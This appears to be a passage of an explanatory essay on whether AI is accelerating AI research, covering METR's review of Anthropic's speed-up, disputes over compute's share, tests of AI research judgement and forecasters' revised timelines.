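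Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-reports, but more code can mean more attempts without a matching increase in discoveries. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader wrote that AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

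### The redacted evidence

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, which they did. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real danger if the loop is strong. It also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for an intelligence explosion as that evidence gets stronger.

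METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

If a company gives its researchers an AI assistant that doubles their output but never improves, progress in successive years might run at 1, 2, 2 and 2 times the original pace. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the sequence might be 1, 2, 5 and 20. Someone who measured only the first two years could not tell the two cases apart.

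METR's main estimate compares two periods, before and after October 2025, so it has this limitation. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, as a strengthening loop would cause them to. But a few months of data are weak evidence, and most of the details are secret.

The strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration also requires staff and compute to stay fixed, and at Anthropic they did not. If compute keeps growing, a loop well below the threshold can still permanently double the pace of progress, as in the earlier example with research returns of 0.5. The doubling METR observed is therefore compatible with either an intelligence explosion or a large speed-up that goes no further.

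METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It inferred a significant risk that the acceleration would get stronger. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final view.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% attributed to AI. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, and some of the resulting progress then comes from the extra compute.

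Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress}\propto(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress is twice as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Without extra compute, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the speed of progress.

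On this account, only 55% of the joint effect comes from AI's labour. That is 44% when applied to METR's 80%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR had ruled out an acceleration in training compute, but this objection is about compute for experiments, which make up most of the compute that AI companies use for research.

The objection depends on whether Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Even if it did, AI in a sense caused the whole doubling, since the extra chips would have been less useful without it. But whether the doubling also required more chips matters for the software loop, because a company cannot keep doubling its chips every time its researchers become twice as productive. If it has to, the loop will slow down when growth in the chip supply does.

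A company could learn much more by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour could keep the cost down. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, because no public figures exist for the agents' share.

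### When the results are easy to score

AI already does some kinds of research well. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

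This is real research, and some of it concerns behaviour that people find difficult to control. But the agents had a number to lower, so they could try a method, check whether it helped, and keep whatever worked. An agent with that feedback can try many bad ideas and still make progress, which is much harder for someone who has to choose one direction for a year's work. The models were also small, so we don't yet know how well the methods would work on the largest ones.

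Company tests show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems. The same generation of models rarely succeeded at complicated debugging.

### When they are not

The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 tested AI on open-ended research. Agents produced two papers over six days with $3,000 of model credits, and reviewers rejected both. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and reviewers often reject people's papers too. Newer models have since come out, so the result is mainly evidence that AI could not reliably do this kind of work at the time.

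Judging ideas may be harder for AI than carrying them out. In *TASTE*, from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

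Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and they did no better. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly below it. With so few pairs, that score is no reason to think the model's judgement had got worse. But Astra is much better than its predecessors at many other things, and the test showed no such improvement.

The test's labels record what experts preferred, and experts can be wrong about which research will be useful. Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 beat the humans half of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Both results could be right, because making decisions within AI research is a different task from comparing safety proposals. Neither result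 shows that AI has, or lacks, a single ability called research taste.

Poor judgement would slow the loop more when ideas take more time and computing power to test. Agents can test nearly every idea if each test takes a few minutes. But if a test takes a month on thousands of chips, someone has to choose the most promising ideas first, and for now humans usually do that.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

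These differences suggest that AI progress could accelerate in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which are useful across the economy. The software loop can run if only the narrow capabilities improve. A company's models might therefore improve faster than usual at making training efficient, while their ability to manage a hospital improves at the usual pace.

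Progress would probably be faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check, including mathematics, algorithm design and much of programming, than on other tasks. METR's finding fits this, since its estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the acceleration extended to others.

Progress in algorithms could itself be uneven. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total computation from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. However much AI improves the second part, training can't become more than twice as efficient unless the first part improves too.

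Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then stalls. Some of those parts also have limited room for improvement. For instance, if the code that runs on a company's chips uses half of their theoretical capacity, perfect code could at most double the speed. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code was a gain of this type. Designing a new kind of model has much more room for improvement, but designs take longer to test.

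Faster progress on narrow tasks might still spread to broader ones. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help with messy tasks that have little training data. So the gap between narrow and broad abilities need not be permanent, though nobody knows how long it would take to close.

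### How forecasters read the evidence

Many forecasters had not expected a doubling by 2026. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. That is a larger speed-up than METR found at one company, and it is measured differently. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

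On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

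Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is a good reason to expect automated researchers sooner, whether or not the loop can sustain itself. It is a weaker reason to expect the acceleration they think could follow, because replacing the best researchers doesn't guarantee that each improvement will make the next one come faster. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extended a trend in Anthropic's data and got a similar date, with research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but the results on judgement give some reason to doubt this.

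Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast three days after the AI Futures Project did. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

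In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel adds that AI already works at about 10 times human speed and doesn't need nights or weekends off, so one automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a week has 168 hours and most people work around 40. But the estimate measures hours of work rather than results, and if every researcher in a company worked 50 times as much, most would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Patel's case is stronger if AI can find many improvements through small, quick experiments, as it found many of its mathematical results through persistence.

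Ege Erdil, who helped produce some of the early estimates of research returns, expects this to take longer. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance within about two years is still high for an event of this size, so both he and Patel take the fast outcome seriously and disagree largely about how likely it is.

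Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on the date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think that how soon AI has large effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital, for example, would still have to test a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if the research behind the system had taken only an afternoon.
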